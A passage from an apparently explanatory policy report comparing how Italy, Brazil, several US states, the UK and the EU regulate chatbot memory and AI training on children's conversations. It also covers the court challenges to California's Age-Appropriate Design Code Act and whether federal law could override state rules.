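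When the Italian regulator fined Luka in 2025, it also opened a separate investigation into how the company trained Replika's language model. It asked what data Luka had used, how it had assessed the risks and whether it had removed or disguised users' identities. Italy has questioned Replika's training but, in the cases described here, has not prohibited it. Its order affected memory only indirectly, because a company barred from processing a user's data also cannot store memories of that user.

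Brazil's 2024 order dealt directly with AI training. The regulator threatened Meta with a fine of 50,000 reais a day, then about $9,000 and a tiny sum for Meta. The company still stopped the training and temporarily withdrew its generative AI tools from Brazil, so the threat of losing permission to use the data seems to have mattered more than the fine. The ban still covers minors' posts on Meta's platforms, but it sets no rules for what a chatbot remembers. A broader Brazilian law on children's online safety, in force since March 2026, requires the most protective privacy settings by default.

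| Measure | Training on children's chats | Memory | What agreement can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA rule, as amended in 2025 | No ban; operator's stored data need a deletion deadline | No separate rule | Most uses, but not the limits on collection and storage |
| Adam's Law, California | Probably banned unless necessary for the service, safety or legal reasons | Off by default for under-18s, with a looser rule from 16 | A parent can turn memory on |
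| New York's two laws | Probably needs the teenager's informed consent | No use of personal matters after 12 hours or in a new session | Training, but not memory |
| UK Children's Code | Separate choice if it goes beyond the service the child is using | Off by default if it amounts to profiling | The child may be able to turn either on |
| GDPR | Needs a legal ground, which is harder to justify for children | Only necessary data by default | Consent is one possible legal ground |
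| Brazil's order against Meta | Banned for minors' data on its platforms | Not covered | Nothing while the ban lasts |

### California's design code in court

American companies can object to such duties under the First Amendment, an option European companies mostly lack. The leading case concerns California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which legislators modelled on the British Code and passed unanimously in 2022. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued before the Act took effect.

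In September 2023 federal judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole Act. She relied partly on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling doctors' prescribing records to drug marketers. If selling or using data can count as speech, limits on what a website does with a child's data need a strong justification, and she found that California had not provided one.

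In August 2024, the federal appeals court for the western states largely disagreed, keeping the block on only one main part, the duty to write impact assessments. This duty required companies to report whether their designs could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content and to plan how to reduce that risk. The court held that this turned companies into "censors for the State" and was probably unconstitutional, but added that a duty to assess other kinds of risk might be acceptable. It sent the remaining provisions, including the data rules, back to the judge because she had not considered the full range of situations they covered.

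In March 2025 Judge Freeman blocked the whole Act again, this time mainly because she thought its scope depended on the content of websites. A year later the appeals court narrowed that order too. It decided that NetChoice had not shown the Act's scope to be unconstitutional across the board, and it lifted the block on the Act's age-estimation rule. But it left the limits on using children's data and on manipulative design blocked, because phrases such as "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being and the "best interests of children" were too vague for companies to know what they could not do. The lower court still has to decide whether the other provisions can stand without the blocked ones.

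These rulings are preliminary, but they suggest how legislators should write duties for chatbots. The data rules failed in the appeals court because California adopted a standard like those that Balkin, Richards and Hartzog propose but didn't say what would breach it, not because the court regarded the rules as censorship. A rule barring operators from training general models on under-18s' conversations would avoid that problem. It would also apply whatever the child writes about, so it wouldn't favour some opinions over others. Under *Sorrell*, a company could still argue that training a model is part of preparing speech. But the Supreme Court objected in that case to a law that let almost everybody except marketers use the records, and it indicated that a broad privacy rule with a few well-justified exceptions would be easier to defend.

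By this reasoning, some parts of Adam's Law are safer than others. Its memory default covers all earlier conversations, regardless of subject, and its data rules name the permitted purposes. But its bans on "excessive praise" and on encouraging emotional reliance regulate what a chatbot says, and a company could argue that they are vague and content-based. New York's law is more open to challenge because most of its twelve features are kinds of output, including opinions and flattery, and its memory rule applies only to particular subjects. Commenting on an earlier version in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State warned of "serious constitutional, privacy, and security concerns".

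States could reply that a chatbot's output is not the company's speech. In May 2025 the federal judge hearing Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI declined to hold, at that stage, that Character.AI's output was protected speech. Other courts have yet to settle the question. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) from JCOTS, Virginia's legislative commission on technology, takes a more cautious approach, recommending that lawmakers regulate design features instead of content and require defaults that respect privacy.

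### Whether federal law could override the states

COPPA bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent" with it. Companies have argued that this blocks most state claims about young children's data. The same appeals court rejected that reading in *Jones v. Google*, a case about YouTube's tracking of children, and held that states may provide remedies for conduct that COPPA already forbids. The FTC supported the court's interpretation. It is less clear whether states may set stricter rules. A company could argue that a California ban on training with children's data is inconsistent with a federal rule that lets parents consent to it. California could answer that a company can obey both, because COPPA never requires anyone to train on a child's data. COPPA does not cover 13- to 17-year-olds, so the problem does not arise for them.

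The wider threat to state laws comes from attempts to make AI regulation a federal matter. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave state child-safety protections in place. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but it can lead to lawsuits, and the child-safety exemption applies to the proposed legislation and does not expressly cover the task force.

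The House and Senate have not agreed on a new children's privacy bill. If they do, its pre-emption clause will determine whether it sets a minimum that states can exceed or replaces state laws. A minimum would extend some protection to children in states that have passed nothing. A law that replaced state rules with parental consent could remove New York's memory rule and California's limits on data use before regulators find out whether they work.
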